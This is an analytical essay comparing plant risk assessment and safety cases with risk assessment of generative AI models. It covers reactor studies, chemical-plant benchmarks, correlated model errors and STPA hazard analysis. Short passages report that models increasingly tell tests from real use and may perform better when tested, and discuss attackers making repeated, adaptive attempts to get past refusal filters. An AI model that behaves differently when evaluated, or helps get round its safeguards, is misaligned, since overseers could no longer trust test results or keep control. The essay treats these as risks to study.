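# Risk assessment of general-purpose generative models compared with safety cases in regulated industries

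## How well plant risk estimates and safety cases have held up

Regulators judge many nuclear and chemical plants partly on two kinds of document. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do, by following chains of events and giving each step a probability. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. AI researchers and companies have begun to borrow from both for general-purpose generative models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. These are trained AI models that produce text, code, images or actions and serve many different uses, whereas a plant does one job in one place. How much the borrowed methods can offer depends first on how well they have worked in plants.

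A plant's own operating record is too short to check its PRA. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) point out in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that if an analyst predicts one disaster in a million years, forty years without one are negligible evidence that the prediction was right. The available checks are indirect. Reviewers have examined the calculations, statisticians have compared predictions with the record of whole fleets of reactors, and European researchers have twice had several teams assess one plant to see how far their answers differed. The evidence on safety cases is thinner and comes largely from inquiries after accidents.

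### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first full PRA of a nuclear reactor began in 1972. The US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the likelihood and consequences of a major accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling" because a modern reactor had thousands of safety components. Commercial reactors had run for too few years to measure a meltdown rate directly, so Rasmussen's team estimated one from component failure rates, using event trees and fault trees. Their study, published in October 1975 and known by its report number, WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

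In response to strong criticism of the calculations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed an outside review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members were chosen for their differing views on nuclear safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the fault-tree and event-tree method was sound, and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much.

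The reviewers gave no corrected number because they found reasons to think the estimate was too low and reasons to think it was too high. Rasmussen's team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, where one event disables several safeguards at once, and that probably made the estimate too low. The reviewers also doubted the conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. Two other choices would have raised the estimate. The team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975, and it often filled gaps in the data with the cautious values that regulators prefer. Even a careful analyst also cannot prove that a fault tree contains every way of failing. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough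 to show with high confidence that the melt rate was far below what experience already implied.

The reviewers criticized the presentation more harshly. An official NRC history quotes their complaint about the "soothing tones" of an executive summary that left out the uncertainty. The Commission accepted the findings and told its staff to be careful with PRA. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, remembered "a chilling effect on the staff".

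Experts were still arguing about WASH-1400's main risk estimate when the kind of accident it had pointed to occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had found that much of the risk came from ordinary operating disturbances, small coolant leaks and human error, whereas regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its rules reflected this finding. Six months later, a routine loss of feedwater at Three Mile Island led to a relief valve sticking open. Coolant drained through the valve, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling.

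### Counting the melted cores

The nuclear industry thought the reviewers were too severe. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund, had reviewed WASH-1400 itself, and *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared its findings with the committee's. It concluded that the WASH-1400 results were probably pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. Multiplying the core-melt figure by 4 would give 1 melt in 5,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) tested the core-melt prediction against three sets of reactors: American commercial light-water reactors, light-water reactors worldwide, and the worldwide set plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the WASH-1400 figure could not be an underestimate.

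That confidence came before inspections inside the damaged Three Mile Island reactor established that about half its core had melted. Chernobyl followed in 1986, and in 2011 three reactors melted at Fukushima Daiichi. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. At the WASH-1400 rate of 1 melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts is about 1 worldwide and 0.25 in the United States. The table compares simple counts of melts with these expected numbers. Its last column gives the chance of at least that many melts if the WASH-1400 rate were correct, assuming melts are independent random events (a Poisson process).

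| What one counts | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| World, each accident once | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| World, each melted core | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| World, with three earlier partial melts | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.001% |

The three partial melts in the last row took place at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Rasmussen's team had not studied those types of reactor, or Chernobyl's. Leaving out all four accidents is fair if the study is judged only on the types it covered, and doing so makes its estimate look more accurate. Including naval reactors improves the comparison further, because they add operating years but no melts.

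The same history can be read as fair agreement with the estimate or as plain refutation of it, depending on choices that reasonable people make differently. American experience alone cannot settle the question, because a single event is compatible with a very wide range of rates. The choice between counting three accidents and counting five cores matters most. At Fukushima one tsunami knocked out the emergency power of several reactors, so the three melts there were not independent and the 0.4% figure overstates the case against WASH-1400. But the Lewis group had said that WASH-1400 handled such earthquake-triggered common causes badly. On most of these counts the estimate looks optimistic by a factor of about three to five. That is respectable for a first attempt at such a calculation, but it would matter a good deal to a regulator enforcing a fixed limit.

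### Several teams, one ammonia plant

Comparing a risk estimate with actual accidents tests whether it is accurate. A weaker test is whether two competent teams assessing the same plant get the same answer, because if their answers differ, at least one is wrong.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran the first such exercise for chemical plants between 1988 and 1990. Eleven teams assessed an ammonia installation with a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage. According to an entry in CORDIS, the EU's register of research projects, one consultancy was to run its risk software twice, once quickly on the default settings and once in detail, while a Dutch ministry ran the quick version independently. This would help separate differences between analysts from differences between methods. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou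 and Christou, 2000) reports that there were very large differences between the eleven teams' results, and that the organisers could not trace the sources of these differences in enough detail.

The second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those sources. Seven teams from research institutes, consultancies and a national regulator visited an ammonia storage site together, then analysed it using the same documents. Six teams estimated how often accidents would happen. The seventh, following a different national tradition, counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each accident. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that one team estimated the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks would break once in 270 years, while another estimated once in almost 7 million years.

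Some of the spread came from the way the exercise was set up. For one 10-inch pipe, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year and another assumed continuous use, and teams analysed lengths of between 10 and 900 metres. The organisers therefore specified such details and asked for new estimates. The next table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change.

| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
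|---|---|---|
| 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Shared assumptions removed most of the disagreement over pipes but little of it over unloading arms. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude (factors of ten to a hundred), except for the truck arm. But their own figures show that the gap for the truck tank widened, because one team's revised estimate was more than 600 times its first.

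One team split the truck arm accident into four possible causes: the arm itself breaking, the truck moving off by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess how likely the other three were, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that without it the spread between the teams' estimates would have been ordinary. That may be so, but this team also considered more ways for the arm to fail than the others did. The other teams may have agreed partly because they relied on similar data for the one cause that had any.

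Elsewhere the teams disagreed about what they were estimating. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean the instant release of everything in it, others a leak held inside the outer concrete wall, and one the loss of 40% of the roof. Estimates of the share of ammonia that would evaporate when a ship's tank spilled onto water ranged from 8% to 60%. In the worst weather considered, estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill one person in a hundred ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

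Planners use these risk estimates to decide where to allow building, so differences this large affect people who live nearby. Estimates of the average radius of the zone with a yearly death risk above 1 in 100,000 ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. At the lower threshold of 1 in a million, which the Dutch used for new plants, the range was narrower, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

Rae and colleagues reviewed the benchmark exercises and reported differences of up to six orders of magnitude, with differences of three orders common. The widest gap in the ASSURANCE frequencies is a little over four orders. Either figure supports their inference that a method that gives such different answers when different people use it cannot be accurate enough to compare with a fixed limit. Terje Aven's *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) draws a milder conclusion from three case studies, that such assessments do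 not in general meet the usual criteria of reliability and validity, though some do under certain conditions.

### Safety cases and the loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the government's inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely met a hot-air duct, a hazard that had been in the design for decades. He judged that a competent safety case would have found the hazard and prevented the loss. Those who compiled the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after some thirty years of service, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

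Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer known for STPA, a method of searching a system for possible dangers, thought the problem extended beyond one careless project. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that writing a document to prove a system safe invites confirmation bias. People given that task look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, and they can do so in good faith. In hazard analysis, they instead look for ways the system could kill someone.

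Safety-case practitioners answer that a good case already includes a search for hazards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the practitioners' term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They say a safety case must rest on hazards that engineers identify and control from the start of design, and that engineers must keep it up to date until the system is retired. Tim Kelly, a leading figure in the field, made a similar complaint about "safety case shelf-ware" in 2008, before the Nimrod findings appeared. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", a name meant to keep attention on what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues.

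The practitioners' answer is reasonable advice but a weaker defence of the method, because if every case that fails was by definition done badly, no accident can count against safety cases. A proper test would compare similar systems built with and without safety cases, or have some engineers argue that a design is safe while others look for hazards in it, and see which group finds more. There is very little evidence of that kind. Rae and colleagues searched for empirical work on quantitative assessment and found hardly any that directly addressed whether it met the claims made for it. They had earlier found the same for safety techniques in general.

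Supporters of safety cases can point to how widely they have been adopted. British nuclear regulation formally introduced them in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) credits risk modelling with part of the dramatic safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Risk modelling may well deserve that credit, but those industries also improved their equipment, training and inspection over the same decades, and the overall trend cannot show how much each contributed.

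### Weak points and rankings

Plant risk methods are better supported when they compare one danger or design with another, because much of the error then affects both sides equally and cancels out. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, regards finding the main contributors to risk and choosing between design options as the proven uses of the technique. He calls checking a result against an official risk limit, without a full account of the uncertainty, "a fairly arbitrary exercise". He adds that the options must be similar enough for the analyst to treat them in the same way, as with two routes for a new road. Comparing road with rail transport may require two different models, whose errors may not cancel.

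ASSURANCE provides a small direct test of rankings. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the six teams that estimated frequencies all ranked the bursting of a truck tank as the least likely accident, though their frequencies for it differed by a factor of about 150. Four of the six ranked an accident with the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, with frequencies that differed by a factor of about 12. The other two gave that accident a far lower frequency and ranked a pipe break first. The seventh team, which only counted barriers and took no account of how good each one was, nearly reversed the order, ranking the truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely. Rough numbers seem to have produced a better ranking here than no numbers, though only one team worked without them.

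The teams agreed fully only on which accident was least likely. In the first round, one team ranked the 10-inch pipe first and another ranked it second to last, largely because they had made different assumptions about its use. The assumptions behind a ranking therefore need as much scrutiny as those behind an absolute figure, even if a ranking can stay correct despite larger errors.

Lewis and colleagues had recommended a similar division of labour in 1978. They wanted the NRC to use fault trees to map how accidents unfold and to direct research and inspection, but generally to avoid absolute probabilities where the data were poor. Rae and colleagues reject outright the claim that quantitative risk assessment is accurate, but still think that doing it well probably helps people design safer systems. They add that nobody has tested whether it does so better than cheaper, non-quantitative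 methods.

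## Why the comparison with plants fits generative models poorly

Some researchers want to apply the risk assessment methods used for plants to general-purpose generative models, which developers train and deployers build into many different products. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of probabilistic risk assessment for these models, but conceded that the method needs substantial changes to work. The objections to using plant methods this way vary a good deal in strength, and several also apply to their use in plants.

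### No fixed purpose

An engineer assessing an ammonia tank knows what the tank is for, where it stands and who lives nearby. A model's developer cannot know the equivalent facts before release, because the same model may draft advertisements in one office and summarise patients' records in another. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. It concludes that nobody can usefully assess a model's "general" safety, because hazards depend on the use.

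Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reach a similar conclusion about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. Ordinary emails do the same, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, in email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

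Their argument is narrower than its title suggests. They apply it mainly to misuse, say it is weaker for accidents, and exempt material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. One of their examples is also dated. They wrote that information on making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part for a bioterrorist was the laboratory work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, record that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

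In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. This seems right. A fault in the model reaches every product built on it, so the developer has good reason to look for faults before release. But the developer can follow the chain of events only as far as the model's output, and the hospital or bank that uses the output has to work out what could happen next. A chemical company, by contrast, can analyse the whole chain itself because it owns the tank, the pipes and the alarms.

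### Failure records and what to divide by

PRA usually draws on past failures and well-understood behaviour, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that models offer little of either. They also list analysing rare events with limited data as one of its strengths, and the Reactor Safety Study supports this, since Rasmussen's team had no measured meltdown rate. PRA can therefore work without a long record of accidents, but it still needs some record. Rasmussen's team could use data from pumps and valves that had already run for years, whereas a model has no parts with a comparable history.

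Models do get a great deal of use. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If we assume, for illustration, that each user holds ten conversations a week and that one conversation in 10 million produces a harmful answer, users hold 12 billion conversations a week and receive 1,200 harmful answers, or about 62,000 a year.

A failure rate of 1 in 10 million is 500 times lower than the 1 in 20,000 that Rasmussen's team estimated for core melts, but the first rate is per conversation and the second is per reactor per year. At Rasmussen's rate, the whole history of nuclear power would have produced about one melt. The users in the example have 12 billion conversations a week, which would produce about 1,200 failures at the lower rate.

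The events also differ, because a core melt is always serious, whereas the severity of a harmful answer depends on the setting. If an answer gives a drug dose ten times too high, a pharmacist who notices the error loses a minute, but a parent treating a sick child at night may not notice it. The 1,200 answers could therefore cause no injuries or dozens of deaths at the same rate. A "conversation" is also an imprecise unit, since it may be one question about a recipe or several hours' work by an agent (a model that acts through software tools) with access to a company's accounts.

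Heavy use does let analysts collect evidence faster than they could at any plant. If an analyst sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that harmful answers are rarer than 1 in 10 million would therefore take 30 million conversations without one, and the users in the example would have that many in 25 minutes. But the estimate holds only if someone can recognise the harmful answers, many of which do their damage after the conversation ends, and it applies to next month only if users behave as they did this month. Analysts can therefore learn much more from records of use about common, visible failures than about rare, severe ones.

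### Parts that nobody designed

Fault trees trace an accident back to combinations of component failures, so they require a system that divides into components. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of electricity supply. Engineers can list the generators, lines, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the figures according to how the parts connect. A neural network does not divide this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and engineers do not assign a function to any of them. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown" and conclude that their behaviour is less predictable than that of systems built from a design.

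Testing the whole model avoids part of this difficulty, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model may therefore perform better when tested, whereas a pump works the same whether or not an inspector is present.

Plants also include things that nobody designed part by part, such as their operators. Touzet and colleagues say that the mixture of human error and equipment failure at Three Mile Island was better suited to probabilistic methods than to the older practice of checking that a plant could survive a fixed list of accidents. Plants contain opaque software as well. The NRC (2024) warns in its guidance on digital control systems that hidden design defects can survive verification and testing until an unusual event triggers them.

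Plant designers limit how much depends on any one operator or program by writing procedures and installing automatic systems that act when the operator does not. A deployer can add similar safeguards to a generative model. If a model prepares bank transfers, ordinary software can reject any transfer above a set amount, and an engineer can analyse that software in the usual way. The model's opacity therefore matters less where the deployer controls what the model can do. These safeguards do not help with advice that a person has already read and acted on.

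### Copies that fail together

Chemical engineers often use layers-of-protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will get past a series of safeguards. The method multiplies the safeguards' chances of failure together, which assumes that they fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands would then fail together once in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables the other as well. These common-cause failures occur once in 1,000 demands. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each safeguard, still coincide by chance about once in 12,300 demands. Adding the two gives 0.1081% instead of 0.01%, so accidents become about eleven times as frequent. The general formula for the chance that both safeguards fail is

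βp + [(1 − β)p]²

where p is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause. With p at 1%, a β of only 1% doubles the accident rate, and a β of 50% multiplies it by 50.

The NRC's 2024 guidance notes that common-cause failures usually affect identical systems. In its plant models, the NRC groups components as having a high potential to fail together if they are similar in features such as function, manufacturer, maintenance and surroundings. Copies of a generative model are an extreme case, because every copy is the same file of learned numbers. Unlike two valves from one factory, which wear out at different speeds, copies of a model do not wear out. If one copy answers a question wrongly, the others will usually give the same wrong answer, apart from some randomness in how models choose words. A deployer who uses a second copy to check the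 first therefore gains little protection.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right if they had made the same mistake.

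Software engineers met the same obstacle long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program, and a vote among the versions decides each output. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that the teams' programs often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested N-version programming with programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs, the share fell below 30%.

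Checking models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 8%. An analyst who measured shared failures between two safeguards and extended the figure to a whole stack could likewise underestimate how often the entire stack fails.

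Models from different companies can make similar errors, and shared training material is a likely cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that this is because the models learned from much of the same internet text, went through similar later training and share a basic architecture. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, which makes the exact figures less certain.

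None of these experiments gives a value of β for a real safeguard, because they measure shared mistakes on examination questions rather than shared failures to block dangerous requests. They show that independence is a poor default assumption and that the choice of models matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds, across 38 models, that groups selected for differences in how they produce text settled on the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable groups.

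Shared faults are also easier to correct in some cases. A developer that finds one can update every copy it hosts, though not the copies users have downloaded. Plant owners have to replace a bad valve design plant by plant. Plant methods already include a term for common causes, so shared faults are a reason to use larger values for that term rather than to reject the calculation. Rasmussen's team had no good way to choose those values either.

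### People who try again

Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Touzet and colleagues point out that such a calculation understates the risk, because attackers learn from each failure and improve their next attempt. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares training models to refuse harmful requests with computer security, a contest in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

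Khlaaf and West answer that misuse of a new technology is not a new problem, and cite nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. Nuclear operators have also long planned for sabotage, usually by defending against a specified type of attacker without estimating how often attacks will occur. But a saboteur has to get past guards and risks arrest each time. Trying to misuse a model can take almost no effort, and anyone can copy the wording that worked.

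Computer security is a closer comparison than plants, but stable probabilities are hard to estimate there too. Touzet and colleagues say that security risk models quickly become obsolete as attackers change their methods, and that many victims do not publish what happened to them.

Misuse also changes which risk an assessor should measure. A chemical plant's ammonia tank can't leak if it is never built, so an assessor can attribute the whole risk of a leak to the plant. But an attacker refused by one generative model can turn to another model or a search engine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want assessors to estimate the marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do. Working with a larger group, they judged that the marginal risk of openly released models was low for automated searches for software weaknesses and substantial for sexual images made without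 consent. That judgement dates from early 2024, and marginal risk can change whenever someone else releases a model.

### Assessments that go out of date

A power reactor runs for decades on a design that changes slowly. Wisakanto and colleagues say a model's decision rules often change, because developers and deployers retrain models for particular tasks and developers replace them with new releases. According to Bengio and colleagues, by February 2026 coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. An assessment of the earlier agents' abilities would have been a poor guide to those of agents a year later.

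Plants also change, and safety-case practitioners already expect engineers to update a case until the system is retired. Touzet and colleagues want AI risk models revised in the same way whenever new tests and incidents come in. The principle applies easily to AI, but the pace of plant assessment may be too slow. The ASSURANCE exercise took three years and covered one ammonia site, which did not change in that time. An AI assessor with a few months has to reuse earlier work, and needs good evidence that the new model resembles the old one in the respects that matter.

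### Harms without a common unit

Plant assessments mostly count deaths and releases of dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues describe a much wider range of harms from general-purpose models, including scams, blackmail, intimate images made without consent, loss of jobs and weaker human autonomy. Some of these can be measured in money. Touzet and colleagues note that banks state the loss they should not exceed on 95 days in 100, and that cyber insurers want expected yearly losses. But money is a poor measure of the harm an intimate image does to its victim, and it is hard to define a unit of lost autonomy.

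Engineers had to make similar judgements before AI. Khlaaf and West describe a distinction made by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Under what Starr called an individual value system, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, because each further day harms that person more. If the days are simply added up, the two cases are equal. A better model of accidents would not settle which method to use, because the choice depends on values. The choice matters a great deal for a product that may do small harms to millions of people and large harms to a few.

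### Nuclear language and lower standards

Khlaaf and West object more to how AI developers use the nuclear comparison than to the comparison itself. They say developers describe AI as dangerous on a nuclear scale, then cite a race with China as a reason to drop risk limits from the nuclear era. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ended with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and West think AI developers both measure the risk and decide how much of it the public should accept.

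Khlaaf and West call the accompanying change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". In engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a preset target. They complain that Google DeepMind, in its published safety framework, instead uses a safety case to help set the target. They also find that developers promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or quantifying it.

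The complaint about targets is sound, because a developer that writes both the target and the argument can always make them match. But a numerical limit would not be enough, because someone would still have to estimate the risk to compare with it, and the ASSURANCE teams could not agree even roughly on the risk from a single unloading arm. The insistence on assessing specific uses also leaves a gap. A hospital can commission an assessment of its own system, but someone has to consider criminal use of a public chatbot before release, because the criminal will not commission one.

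Hatz (2025) defends the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists familiar objections, including that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, that software is hard to detect and that people disagree about AI's risks. She argues that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

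Her defence fits arms control better than plant licensing. People can learn from a failed treaty even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb, but an engineer who copies a formula needs the two systems to behave alike in the respects it covers. The works on domestic safety regulation, a smaller and newer part of her review, are the closest to licensing, but they mostly borrow institutions such as independent inspectors, incident reports and liability rules, which depend much less on how a reactor works.

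### Fixed requirements and probabilities

Touzet and colleagues looked beyond nuclear power and found that all five of the older industries they examined combined fixed requirements with estimates of probability.

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cooling must cope with a major leak plus the worst single failure of a safety system | Frequency of core damage, releases and harm to the public |
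| Civil aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Hazards rated by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known weaknesses, largely ignoring likelihood | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Stress tests against set scenarios, such as a severe recession | Likely size of losses |
| Submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selected new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

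The US Navy's submarine programme goes furthest, excluding probabilistic estimates from certification because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want AI to combine the two approaches as well, with guarantees for the gravest risks, whose probability they say must be zero.

The survey supports a mixture of safety standards better than it supports a universal standard of zero risk. A severity score for a software weakness does not guarantee that the software is safe, and a bank that passes a stress test can still fail in a crisis that the test left out. The submarine programme aims only for "maximum reasonable assurance". Reactor designers choose a list of accidents that the plant must survive, but the Fukushima reactors melted down after a tsunami larger than their designers had allowed for.

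Touzet and colleagues themselves explain why such a list would be harder to write for AI. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways to list, it may find ways around a rule, and nobody can safely test a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI system. They therefore call for research into models that developers could mathematically prove to be safe.

Deployers can impose some fixed requirements without waiting for those proofs. A cap on bank transfers holds whatever the model produces, provided the software enforcing it works and the model cannot change it. Reactor and submarine engineers already work in a similar way, testing whether the cooling or the hull will hold without first predicting everything the crew might do. Such limits protect only against harms that pass through equipment the deployer controls, so they do not prevent phishing emails or much of the other misuse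 that worries developers.

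## Structured hazard analysis of generative models

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for dangers in a system, such as the possibility that a model sends a bank transfer it should not. Someone has to identify that danger before a deployer can limit it by capping transfers. Much of the work on AI uses Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback instead of the failed parts that fault trees trace.

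### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) justify the method with accidents in which every part worked. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in those sensors. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled all the cars when they travelled by ferry, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks arrived.

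STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, gives commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It chooses its commands using a "process model", its working picture of the thing it controls. Thomas (2013) notes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. For example, the lander's software had recorded a landing that had not happened.

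### The four steps

The analyst first lists the losses that the people affected want to prevent, such as a death or a breach of privacy, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than usual, as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The analyst inverts a hazard to get a safety constraint, so "two aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

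The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. It shows each controller, its commands and the feedback it gets, usually with the greatest authority at the top.

In the third step the analyst takes each command and asks how it could cause a hazard in four ways:

- nobody gives the command when safety requires it
- someone gives it when it is unsafe, or gives it in the wrong form
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
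- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

In a training example from IPA, a Japanese government technology agency, a chemical reactor's computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. Closing the water valve may be harmless at other times, so each entry in the list has to state the circumstances as well as the command.

Last, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a correct command might have no effect. Feedback may be missing or late, the controller's information about the system may be out of date, or the rule it follows may be flawed. The analyst uses each cause to set a requirement for the design, the training or the organisation. This step is the most open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

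### One model as note-taker and tutor

Suppose a developer licenses the same model for two ordinary uses, one by a hospital and one by a company that sells a homework app.

In the hospital, a microphone records the consultation and the model drafts a note. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and nurses, pharmacists and other doctors then act on it. The losses include injury to a patient, exposure of private information and wasted time. One hazard is that the signed record misstates a patient's treatment while somebody is relying on it. The doctor controls the model by starting and stopping the recording and by editing and signing the draft. Hospital managers control the doctor's schedule, including the time available for checking notes, and the developer controls the model through updates.

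In the app, a twelve-year-old enters a mathematics problem and the model replies with help. The losses include a child not learning, and a child confiding something serious without getting an adult's attention. One hazard is that the child hands in correct work that they could not do alone. The model is the controller, because the child largely does what it suggests. The teacher sees only the finished homework, and no adult reads the model's replies before the child does.

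| | Hospital note-taker | Homework tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Wrong treatment injures a patient | A child does not learn the material |
| Who controls what | The doctor controls the model, and the signed note guides other staff | The model guides the child, and the teacher sets the homework |
| Command | Doctor signs the draft | Model gives help |
| Not given | The note stays unsigned, and night staff miss a new allergy | A stuck child gets no hint and gives up |
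| Given wrongly | The draft lists a drug that the patient has stopped taking | The child needs a hint and gets the whole solution |
| Wrong time or order | The doctor signs after the pharmacist has already supplied the drug | The hint arrives before the child has tried |
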